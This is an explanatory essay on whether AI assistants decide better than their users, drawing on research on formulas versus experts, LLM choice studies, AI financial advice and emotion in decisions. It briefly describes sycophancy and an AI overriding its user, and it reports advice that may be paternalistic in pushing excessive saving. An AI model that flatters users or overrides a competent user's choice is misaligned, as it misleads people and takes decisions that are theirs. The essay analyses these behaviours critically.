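# Can an AI assistant make better decisions than its user?

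## The argument for letting an AI assistant decide

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose program that answers questions in ordinary language and, if the user permits it, carries out tasks such as sending an email or booking a flight. People use assistants mostly for practical work, but also consult them about private decisions, such as whether to take a job, leave a partner, start a treatment or buy a house. The argument for letting the assistant make these decisions is that it has a better memory than the user and no feelings to cloud its judgement, and so will choose better.

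People already commonly ask AI assistants for this kind of help. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 38,000 of them, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives, and about a quarter of these conversations concerned work and careers. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used large language models at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second a share of people, and neither figure measures how many people handed a decision over rather than talked it through.

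### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions.

- **P1.** Emotion makes human decisions worse.
- **P2.** The assistant has no emotions.
- **P3.** Faulty memory makes human decisions worse.
- **P4.** The assistant's memory is more reliable than a person's.
- **C1.** So the assistant makes better decisions than its user.
- **P5.** Whoever makes the better decision should be the one who decides.
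- **C2.** So the user should let the assistant decide.

Parts of this argument appear in other writing, often by people who reject it. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, describes the thought behind P1 and P2, which is that people let prejudice, inconsistency and emotion into their decisions, and AI systems seem like the natural remedy. He then asks why an algorithm that can find the perfect candidate for a job couldn't also find the perfect job for the candidate, or tell her whom to marry. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay against what it calls AI deference, presents a more ambitious version of the argument it opposes. In this version, an AI system could combine more knowledge than any person can and reason without tiring, while people eat and drink too much, try things that don't work, and generally fail by their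 own standards.

Even if P1 to P4 are all true, C1 does not quite follow. The premises establish only that people have two defects that the assistant lacks. A coin has no emotions either, and nobody thinks it decides well. To reach C1, we must also assume that the assistant is at least as good as the user in everything else that matters to the decision, or that its advantages in these two respects outweigh any disadvantages. The most obvious possible disadvantages are in its knowledge of the user's values and circumstances.

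The step from C1 to C2 is different because it relies on P5, a moral claim about who ought to decide. C1 is a claim about the quality of decisions, which evidence could in principle settle. If my neighbour manages money far better than I do, I have an excellent reason to ask her advice, but she isn't entitled to my bank password. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence for C1 and still reject C2, so P5 needs its own defence.

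### What an assistant is

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. First they train a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in passages from an enormous body of text. The training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions little by little, and the model learns grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people describe their choices and regrets. In the second stage, human raters compare candidate answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. AI models now do some of this grading too. Anthropic describes one copy of Claude grading another's answers against a written description of how Claude should behave.

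The second stage matters for C1 because raters may approve of answers that aren't good advice. They may prefer an answer that is pleasant to read, and they are not the user. One known result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

At any given moment, the assistant can take into account only the information about a particular user that is in its context window, the text the model can process at one time. This includes the current conversation, any documents the user has supplied, and the developer's instructions. Many products also store notes or past conversations outside the model and add back those the software selects as relevant. A claim that the assistant "remembers" something may therefore refer to its training, the current conversation, or this retrieved material, and P4 could be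 true of one and false of another.

Finally, developers can connect the model to tools so that it can search the web, change a calendar or make a payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "AI agents" for systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. Early in the year, it judged that these agents had become markedly more capable and reliable but still made basic errors that limited their use in many settings.

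### Advice, delegation and override

"Letting the assistant decide" covers more than one arrangement. Under advice, the assistant makes a recommendation, which the user can accept or reject before anything happens. Under delegation, the assistant chooses and acts without asking about each choice. In an override, the assistant acts against what the user wants. Suppose a user receives a job offer by email. If the assistant tells her to accept, it has given advice. If she has told it to deal with the offer as it thinks best, and it accepts, she has delegated the decision. If she has told it to decline and it accepts anyway, it has overridden her.

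C2 is about delegation. The case for taking advice needs only a much weaker premise than P5, because a user can listen to a good adviser without believing that the adviser should decide. Even if she should delegate a decision, it doesn't follow that the assistant may make it if she declines to delegate it. Overriding a competent adult for her own good is paternalism, and defending it requires much stronger premises than the argument contains.

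In practice the division between the user's role and the assistant's is less clear, and people seem to prefer that. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants made separate judgements about how much of the work an AI agent should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. The paper therefore recommends approval checkpoints. Our user might let the assistant compare rents, negotiate the salary and draft the acceptance, but keep the decision herself by requiring it to stop for her approval before sending.

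Something that looks like advice can also work as delegation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes one in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. This is formally advice, because the user could still refuse, but they have said in advance that they won't. In early trials the models consistently handed the decision back. The researchers then made the test harder by adding reasons why the model should decide, such as the user being under stress.

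Sometimes a user cannot check an AI assistant's decisions before they take effect. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores using an AI agent as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, where people settle what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. By the time the proxy is needed, the patient can no longer correct it.

### A job offer in another city

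Comparing the assistant's decision with the user's requires a standard for good decisions. The usual standard is expected value. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes how to apply it. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option and judges how much value they would get from each outcome and how likely it is. They multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Villiger notes that expected value has rivals as a standard of rational choice, and that a person can count as choosing rationally without carrying out the procedure perfectly.

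Suppose our user must decide whether to move. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the move goes well, which she values at 80 on her own scale, and a 0.4 chance that it goes badly, which she values at 20. She values staying at 50.

Moving: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 48 + 8 = **56**

Staying: **50**

She should move. Now suppose she cares more about living near her family than we assumed, so that even the good outcome in the new city is worth only 65 to her.

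Moving: 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 20 = 39 + 8 = **47**

Staying: **50**

Now she should stay, although neither the probabilities nor any other fact about the job or the city has changed. Someone who cares about her family would probably also value staying at more than 50, but I leave that out to keep the calculation simple, and it would only strengthen the result. She should stay if she values the good outcome at less than 70, and she may well not know whether her own figure is 65 or 75.

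The better choice also depends on the chance of success. Moving is better if that chance is above one half under the first set of values, or above two thirds under the second. An assistant could therefore help her decide by correcting her estimate. For example, a correction from 0.6 to 0.7 would make moving the better choice under both sets.

According to Villiger, a rational choice needs beliefs about what the options are, what outcomes each can lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how valuable they are. An assistant can help with all four. It might suggest an option she had overlooked, such as asking the firm for three days a week of remote work, or an outcome she had not considered, such as a rent rise after the first year. It might find figures on how many people in her field leave a new job within two years. To help her judge how much she would value each outcome, it can find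 accounts by people who made a similar move, or ask questions that lead her to notice what she wants. It can also try to predict her values directly, which works only if the relevant data exist. Villiger sets aside the biases of real systems and assumes that an AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data there are, so the analysis describes what assistants could do at their best.

### What "better" means

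C1 is ambiguous in a way that the example brings out. "Better decisions" could mean decisions that rest on more accurate beliefs, such as a chance of success closer to the truth. It could mean decisions that serve the person's own aims better, whatever these are. Or it could mean decisions that give her a better life by some standard independent of her aims, as when we think that a man who wants only to work ninety hours a week would be better off with friends, whether or not he agrees. (What is good for a person, and whether it depends on what she wants, is a dispute of its own.)

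An assistant can be better than its user in one of these senses and worse in another. It might estimate the 0.6 perfectly and still recommend the move to someone who values the good outcome at 65. It would then be better informed than she is but worse at pursuing her aims. Another assistant might serve the ninety-hour man's aims efficiently and leave him with a worse life. People can easily collect evidence for C1 in the first sense and then use it to support C1 in the second or third. For example, statistical rules often predict better than human experts, but this is evidence about the accuracy of beliefs and doesn't show that a rule can choose the right aims.

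A good decision, in any of these senses, can still have a bad result. If a hundred people with our user's original numbers move, the move will go badly for about forty of them, though all hundred decided well. A drunk driver who gets home safely made a bad decision and was lucky. We should judge a decision by what the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, when she made it. So a story about someone who followed an assistant's advice is very weak evidence for or against C1, whether she flourished or suffered.

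This makes C1 awkward to test on personal decisions. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI in settings such as coding or factual search, where they can count how often people follow a wrong answer. They can't do this for a career move, because our user never finds out how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

### From better decisions to the right to decide

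Even if C1 is true, in whichever sense, the next step faces a classic objection from politics. In a 2006 debate at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, the philosopher David Estlund argued against the idea that people who understand economics should have more votes. He called it the expert/boss fallacy and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some principle has to connect knowing best with having authority. The simple principle that whoever knows best may rule looks implausible once we imagine a religious group claiming power because it happens to be right. In a follow-up, *On Bosses*, Estlund added that he did not mean the question rhetorically; it sometimes has a good answer.

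Estlund's objection applies only partly here. He was concerned with laws that bind people who never agreed to them, whereas C2 calls for someone to hand over a decision that is hers to give. Nobody is her boss if she may take it back. But P5, as stated, is as bare as the principle Estlund attacked, and it needs filling in.

The most promising way to do so is to argue that deferring benefits the person who defers. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) develops this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, an expert's directives can bind you if following them lets you act more reliably on the reasons you already have than using your own judgement would, or equally reliably with less time and effort. Expertise is relative to a person and a subject, so an assistant may be an expert for our user on rents but not on how much she would miss her sister. She must also be able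 to tell reliably enough that the assistant is an expert and what its directives require of her. If that is as hard for her as making the decision, she gains nothing by deferring. Viehoff thinks that would-be political rulers normally fail this test. An assistant might pass it on some questions, which would support a version of P5 limited to subjects where the assistant is an expert and the user can tell that it is.

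Even then, deferring need not mean giving up one's own judgement. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that we should treat an accurate system's output as a contributory reason, to be weighed with the rest of our evidence, rather than as a replacement for our own assessment. If the assistant recommends moving and our user knows that the last two people in the post resigned within months, she should weigh that too. One advantage the paper gives for this approach is that it helps people keep their own expertise. It also concedes the risk that someone too sceptical of AI will reject a better judgement in favour of a worse one. If this account is right, the user should give more weight to a more accurate assistant but still deliberate for herself.

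A defender of P5 can reply that caring about who decides, even when it reduces real well-being, is itself a bias, a fetish for process over results. The Cosmos Institute essay raises this objection and answers that choosing, struggling and learning from one's mistakes are part of a good life, so even perfect results would leave a person undeveloped if someone else had done the work. The two sides here disagree about "better" in the third sense. If deciding for oneself is among the things that make a life go well, the assistant's choice has to be better than the user's by enough to make up for the user not having decided.

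It is also not enough to object that the decision is personal. Kozlovski opposes handing over such choices, but concedes that if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd for her to ignore it just because it concerns her own life. Anyone who accepts C1 but resists C2 therefore needs to explain what value there is in deciding for oneself, and how much worse a result one should accept to keep that value.

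## How formulas and AI systems compare with human judgement

The best evidence for C1 is older than AI assistants and does not rely on P1 to P4. It comes from research comparing clinical and statistical ways of predicting what will happen to someone. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the information about the person and forms an overall judgement. Statistical prediction applies a fixed formula to the information, so the same facts always give the same forecast.

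### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. They compared how well experts and formulas predicted such things as who would do well in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

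Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. The formulas' advantage was modest, but it held over experienced judges as well as novices, and it was larger when the experts had material from an interview.

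Even a very crude formula can beat human judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) defended formulas that put a few relevant facts on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. In one of his examples, graduate students predicted the grades of other graduate students. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The equal-weight formula had a correlation of 0.60. Dawes also described a rule for predicting how happy couples would say they were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love.

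These results would stand even if P1 to P4 were all false, because the studies compared the accuracy of predictions, whatever caused the errors. The experts often had the facts on paper in front of them, so forgetting explains little, and few people have strong feelings about a stranger's grades. Someone who thinks that emotion improves decisions and that human memory is excellent still has to explain why the formulas predicted more accurately than the experts.

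### Why simple rules win

Judgements can go wrong in two ways, through bias, which is their average error, and noise, which is their unwanted scatter. Suppose a recruiter predicts how many months new employees will stay. If her predictions are three months too long on average, her bias is three months. If her errors also vary around that average by about four months for irrelevant reasons, such as tiredness or an unusually good previous candidate, her noise is about four months.

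The usual overall score is mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. If we leave out the irreducible error, which nobody could remove because the future is partly unpredictable, it has two parts:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Recruiter: 3² + 4² = 9 + 16 = **25**

Rule with the same bias and no noise: 3² + 0² = **9**

The rule wins although it contains no information that the recruiter lacks. It could even be considerably more biased than she is, since it would need a bias of 5 before its score was as bad as hers. An expert's extra knowledge therefore has to reduce her bias by enough to pay for her inconsistency, and often it doesn't. (It may do so easily if she knows a decisive fact that the rule leaves out, such as that the person has just broken a leg.)

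Dawes's figures fit this explanation. A formula can imitate a particular judge by using the weights that best reproduce her predictions. It keeps her view of what matters but applies it the same way every time. In the grades example, these imitations had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges themselves. But consistency is only part of the explanation, because formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Much of the skill lay in knowing which facts were relevant and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

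### Whether an assistant has the same advantage

Unlike a fixed formula, an assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it usually chooses its words with some randomness. It may also answer differently if the user rewords the question. So we can't give it the rule's score of 9 just because it is a machine.

A user could remove some of this noise by averaging several answers. If an assistant has a bias of 3 and noise of 4, averaging four independent answers reduces noise² from 16 to 4 and the total error (bias² + noise²) from 25 to 13. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, and it doesn't help if a leading phrase in the user's question pushes all four answers in the same direction.

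Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, measured how much irrelevant details affect models' choices. They gave the same choices between gambles to 360 American adults and 20 language models, six of which were intermediate training versions of other models. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. They compared the responses with those of an idealised agent that always takes the higher average payoff. This agent would take the gamble, which pays 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average. If the same amounts were losses, it would accept the certain loss of 3,500.

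The researchers built 324 questions from three such pairs and asked each model every question ten times. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw the odds or only a list of past payoffs.

Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much as the idealised agent would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 among the leading commercial ones. Reordering the options hardly changed their choices. The conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices depended strongly on the order of the options, whether the options were framed as gains or losses, and whether the model was asked for an explanation. People had a correlation of only 0.14, but the researchers think this is because the study used gambles that bring out human departures from the ideal. Order and framing affected people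 less than they affected the conversational models.

A departure from the ideal can be the right choice, because the idealised agent maximises money rather than expected value for the person choosing. If someone values 5,000 at 100 on her own scale and 3,500 at 85, the gamble is worth 80 to her and the certain amount 85, so she should refuse the gamble. Changing a choice because the options have swapped places is harder to defend, whatever the person's values. On that narrower test, the reasoning models had something like a formula's advantage, but the conversational models did not. The study's commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, and three pairs of gambles are a small sample of the decisions people face.

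### A lifetime of financial advice

Real users don't present their problems as neatly defined gambles, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write their own messages to an AI adviser. Each described their finances and asked how much to spend in the coming year and how to invest. After screening, 952 people's messages remained. Their descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned an amount in dollars.

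The researchers then simulated what would happen to 1,000 people who followed the advice from age 22 until they died. For each simulated year, they took a message written by a real person of similar age, income and employment, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. They set the model to low reasoning effort, which they say approximates what most ChatGPT users get. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's changes in pay, employment and markets at random, based on patterns in American data.

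In one example message, a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved struggles to justify spending and wants to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses, automatically investing perhaps 15% to 25% of income, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. The second model translated this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving for the year.

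On the broad questions, the advice was better than what people were doing. A third of the respondents held no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone who followed the advice invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller proportion of their money in shares from about age 45. Nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

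These large improvements come from simulations in which people follow the advice perfectly for decades. When the researchers applied one round of advice to each respondent's actual situation, the share of people investing in the stock market rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulated people also start with no debts and cannot borrow, whereas "debt" was among the most prominent words in the real messages. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore be due to the simulated people's easier circumstances rather than better decisions.

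The advice did worse on three finer points:

- **Income shocks.** When simulated people lost their jobs, their incomes fell by about half, and the advice led them to cut their spending by a similar proportion even if they had ample savings. In the economic model that served as the benchmark, they would draw on those savings and spend almost as much as before.
- **Spending in retirement.** More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's assets, in line with a popular rule of thumb. In the benchmark model, almost nobody withdraws so little.
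- **Rebalancing.** If share prices rise, shares become a larger part of a person's savings, and she has to sell some to restore the mix she intended. The advice mostly concerned new savings and left existing holdings to drift with the market, about twice as much as an earlier study had found real households doing.

The advice also implies unusual patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's, which is normally a little below 1. A discount factor of 1.034 best fits GPT-5.2's advice, as if people cared more about the future than the present. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may be paternalistic, setting a high savings target because people tend to fall short. If so, a user who follows the advice exactly will save too much by her own standards.

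Better prompts solved part of the problem. The researchers wrote a structured "academic" prompt that gave the person's full financial details, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss. In the March 2026 version of Choukhmane and colleagues' paper, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped from 98% to 9%. Rebalancing did not improve. But most people do not write such prompts. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's article on the study, gives the more typical example of someone asking where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

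The advice depends on the question, so it also differs between groups of users. The researchers ran the simulation separately with each group's messages, keeping the random events the same. According to the March version by Choukhmane and colleagues, the gap in wealth by age 60 was about 4% between women and men, about 4% between people with low and high financial literacy, and almost 6%, or nearly $100,000, between people who had never asked AI for financial advice and those who had. Messages from women and from people with low financial literacy led to advice to hold fewer shares, while messages from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to advice to save less.

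To find out where the gender difference came from, the researchers took messages that did not mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women had written, and the remaining third came from the label alone. The label's effect could be a prejudice learned from the training data, or a reasonable inference about how long people live and how much risk they want to take. Either way, a few words that the user may regard as irrelevant change the recommendation in a consistent direction, so asking again would not average the effect away.

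In this study, a "better" decision is one closer to a standard economic model of lifetime saving and spending. The broad recommendations hold across many versions of that model, and most people would probably be glad of an emergency fund. Whether the finer criticisms are right depends more on what the person wants. A retired woman who hopes to leave money to her grandchildren isn't making a mistake by withdrawing 3% a year. The researchers note that respondents rarely mentioned bequests, but a short message may leave out much that matters to the person who wrote it.

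### Assistants as a check on users' biases

Some errors are easier to identify because we can recognise them without knowing what a person values. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies research on behaviour to public policy, tested people for several of these errors. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to four groups. The first group had no AI help, the second could consult an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send that assistant at least one message before answering. The fourth had to consult a version that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving them answers.

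One scenario tested the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of money one can't get back. Participants imagined having booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learning that the library offered a better room for free. Some were told they had paid $300 for the hotel room and others a $30 deposit, neither of which was refundable. Without AI help, those who had paid more were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room. Among those who had to consult the ordinary assistant, the difference was 16 points.

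Another scenario tested outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by its result. A taxi driver chooses a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that does so 15% of the time, and the passenger either catches or misses a flight. In the group without AI, the share who would take the 15% route next time was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught one. Consulting the ordinary assistant reduced the gap to 10 points.

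In the third test, people guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day after being shown either 100 or 50,000, described as a randomly generated number. The median guess was higher among those shown 50,000, by about 24,000 without AI and about 2,000 with it. The smaller gap with AI is less impressive than it looks, because an assistant can supply a figure near the right answer, which is about 9,900.

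In a fourth scenario, the assistant made participants' choices worse. They chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription priced the same as the full package to make the package look like a bargain. The decoy had this effect on participants who had to consult the assistant, but not on those without AI. In BIT's own trials, the assistant could identify the decoy as a trick to sell the package and still recommend the package as the most logical choice.

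The groups that finished the experiment may not be comparable, because only 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary assistant completed it, compared with 94% of those without one, and the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. When BIT gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy problems without AI, those who had used an assistant did no better than the rest. The reflective version of the assistant did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, which suggests that the improvement came from being told the answer.

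### Advice that looks better to readers

Most personal questions have no figures comparable to the taxi driver's 11% and 15%. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from the discussion site Reddit. For each, they collected the highest-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked 161 people whose work involves giving advice, such as teachers, human resources staff and counsellors, to rate and rank the four answers without knowing who or what had written them.

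The raters scored both models' answers higher than the best Reddit comment, and by a wider margin when asked to think about long-term benefit. They could often tell which answers came from AI and preferred them anyway. They rated GPT-4o higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality, although they thought GPT-5's answers were slightly less likely to sacrifice objectivity to please. A model that does better on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily give advice that people rate more highly.

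Nobody in this study followed the advice, so the raters could only guess at its long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but admit that they may not technically be experts. Presentation may also have played a large part. In a second study using 25 of the requests, the GPT-4o answers averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments 113. When a model revised the Reddit comments, they grew to 317 words on average and ranked first overall, ahead of revised GPT-4o answers. Reddit comments revised using the raters' earlier criticisms stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. Length may not be the cause, but assistants trained on human preferences are likely to become good at winning this kind of comparison.

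### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting competitions avoid the problem of taste because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Participants give probabilities for questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a mean squared error, so inconsistency worsens a forecaster's score here too.

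In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of how well people and AI systems predict events. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had already overtaken members of the public, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants.

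Both results are about a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since. Even going by those results, an ordinary person who needs a probability for a public event would probably do better to use the model's forecast than her own. This conclusion doesn't extend to private events, such as whether a particular woman will get on with her new manager, because tournaments don't test forecasts of them.

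### The need for a standard

Every test that compared accuracy or quality of choice scored answers against a standard: the students' actual grades, the higher average payoff, an economic model, how often each taxi route makes drivers late, or what happened by a certain date. The Reddit study relied on readers' opinions because it had no such outcome to use. Researchers set these standards before comparing the answers, and the reliability of each comparison depends on how good its standard is.

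Parts of our user's decision about the job offer fit this pattern. She could reasonably trust a good forecasting system over her hunch about next year's rents, or about how many people in her field leave a new job within two years. If she followed Dawes and scored the two cities on pay, work, housing and distance from her sister, she would probably apply her priorities more consistently than if she thought it over for several evenings.

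But in Dawes's grades example, the grades showed which facts were relevant and whether each counted for or against. In her decision, living five hours from her family might be a strong reason against the move or a strong reason for it, and no later event will show which is correct, as a student's grades would. Somebody has to decide whether the distance counts for or against the move before a formula or an assistant can add anything up.

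## What emotion does in a decision, and whether AI is free of it

Our user may count the distance from her sister against the move because the thought of it makes her sad. If so, her sadness has supplied a consideration that a formula needs but cannot provide. Under P1, emotion is instead a source of error. To test P1, we need to separate feelings about the decision from feelings that have other causes.

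### Integral and incidental emotion

An integral emotion is a feeling that the decision causes, such as a patient's fear of the operation she is considering. An incidental emotion, such as anger from a traffic jam, has another cause but carries over into the decision. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so little is known about their combined effects.

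P1 is most plausible for incidental emotions, because they usually carry no information about the options. If our user is angry about a traffic jam, her anger isn't evidence about the job offer. According to Pham's *Emotion and Rationality*, people often mistake such feelings for reactions to whatever they are considering. Our user might read the offer while still angry and conclude that the salary is an insult.

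The best-supported example concerns risk. In a typical experiment, researchers make people angry or afraid, perhaps by asking them to recall an upsetting event, and then offer them an unrelated choice between a gamble and a safe option. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, showing that anger tends to increase risk-taking and fear to reduce it, though results vary between tasks. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues), which reports three experiments and a meta-analysis, found that carried-over anger was more likely to lead to risky choices in men than in women.

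Even this pattern is less secure than the number of experiments suggests. In one preregistered online study with 7,000 participants, researchers used film clips to make people calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. Ratings from a separate group confirmed that the clips produced these emotions. The researchers found no evidence that any of the emotions changed how much risk people took with real money. The study is stronger evidence against an effect of fear than against an effect of anger, because no group watched clips chosen for anger alone.

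In a more famous study of 57 participants, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) reported that people who had drunk something bitter judged other people's behaviour more harshly. But when Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in eleven samples, they found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Incidental emotions probably distort some decisions, but anyone who relies on the most striking results will overestimate how often and how much.

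Integral emotions can mislead people too. Someone who is terrified of flying may drive instead, which is more dangerous. But the fear that makes a person check a contract twice is also integral, and it may save her a lot of money. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2015) reviews 35 years of research and describes emotions as "sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial" influences on decisions. P1 therefore has to be the claim that people would decide better, on the whole, without emotion, not just that emotion sometimes causes mistakes.

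### Patients who reason well and decide badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, and unusually weak emotional responses. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review that covers this research, describes such patients as having average intelligence and memory but making choices that harm their long-term interests.

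In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour the man listed reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the possible weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man accepted immediately. The day before, the same patient had driven calmly over an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. His lack of emotion seems to have helped him on the ice but left him unable to make a trivial choice.

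Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. *Unconscious knowledge* sets out the mechanism:

1. An experience produces a bodily response, such as a racing heart after a bad investment.
2. The brain stores a link between that kind of situation and that response.
3. When a similar situation arises, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reactivates the response, or a simulation of it in the brain that bypasses the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".
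4. The resulting feeling makes some options attractive and others alarming, so the person doesn't have to examine them all with equal care.

On this account, the patient with two possible dates had plenty of reasons but no feeling that it was time to stop.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce the patients' difficulties in a laboratory. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and faces four decks of cards. She turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from whichever decks she likes, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays her something, but some also make her lose money, and nobody tells her which decks are good.

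| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but large, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare but larger than C's, adding up to $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A or B pay $100 each, or $1,000 in total, but cost $1,250, while ten from C or D pay $500 and cost only $250. A player therefore has to give up the larger immediate gains to come out ahead.

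Healthy players usually try all the decks and gradually move to C and D. The patients kept returning to A and B. In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues also measured how much the players sweated. The ten healthy players began to sweat when they were about to choose from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The six patients showed no such response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

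Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that the healthy players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they objected that the original researchers had asked vague, open-ended questions and so missed what the players knew. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate the deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. Conscious knowledge might therefore have guided them, and the sweating might have been a side effect.

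Defenders can reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* makes this point and adds that Damasio did not intend them to replace reasoning. Maia and McClelland's result also doesn't explain why the patients can describe risks fluently but do not reliably act on what they know, a puzzle described in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026). If knowledge were all that mattered, the three patients who understood the decks should have chosen well.

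The patients' results can also be explained without appealing to bodily signals. In the standard task, decks A and B pay well at first and the losses come later, so players have to abandon an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The damage may have made it hard for them to reverse what they had learned. Some evidence also suggests that the task measures ordinary intelligence. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, cite research in which IQ often predicted people's scores better than emotional intelligence did.

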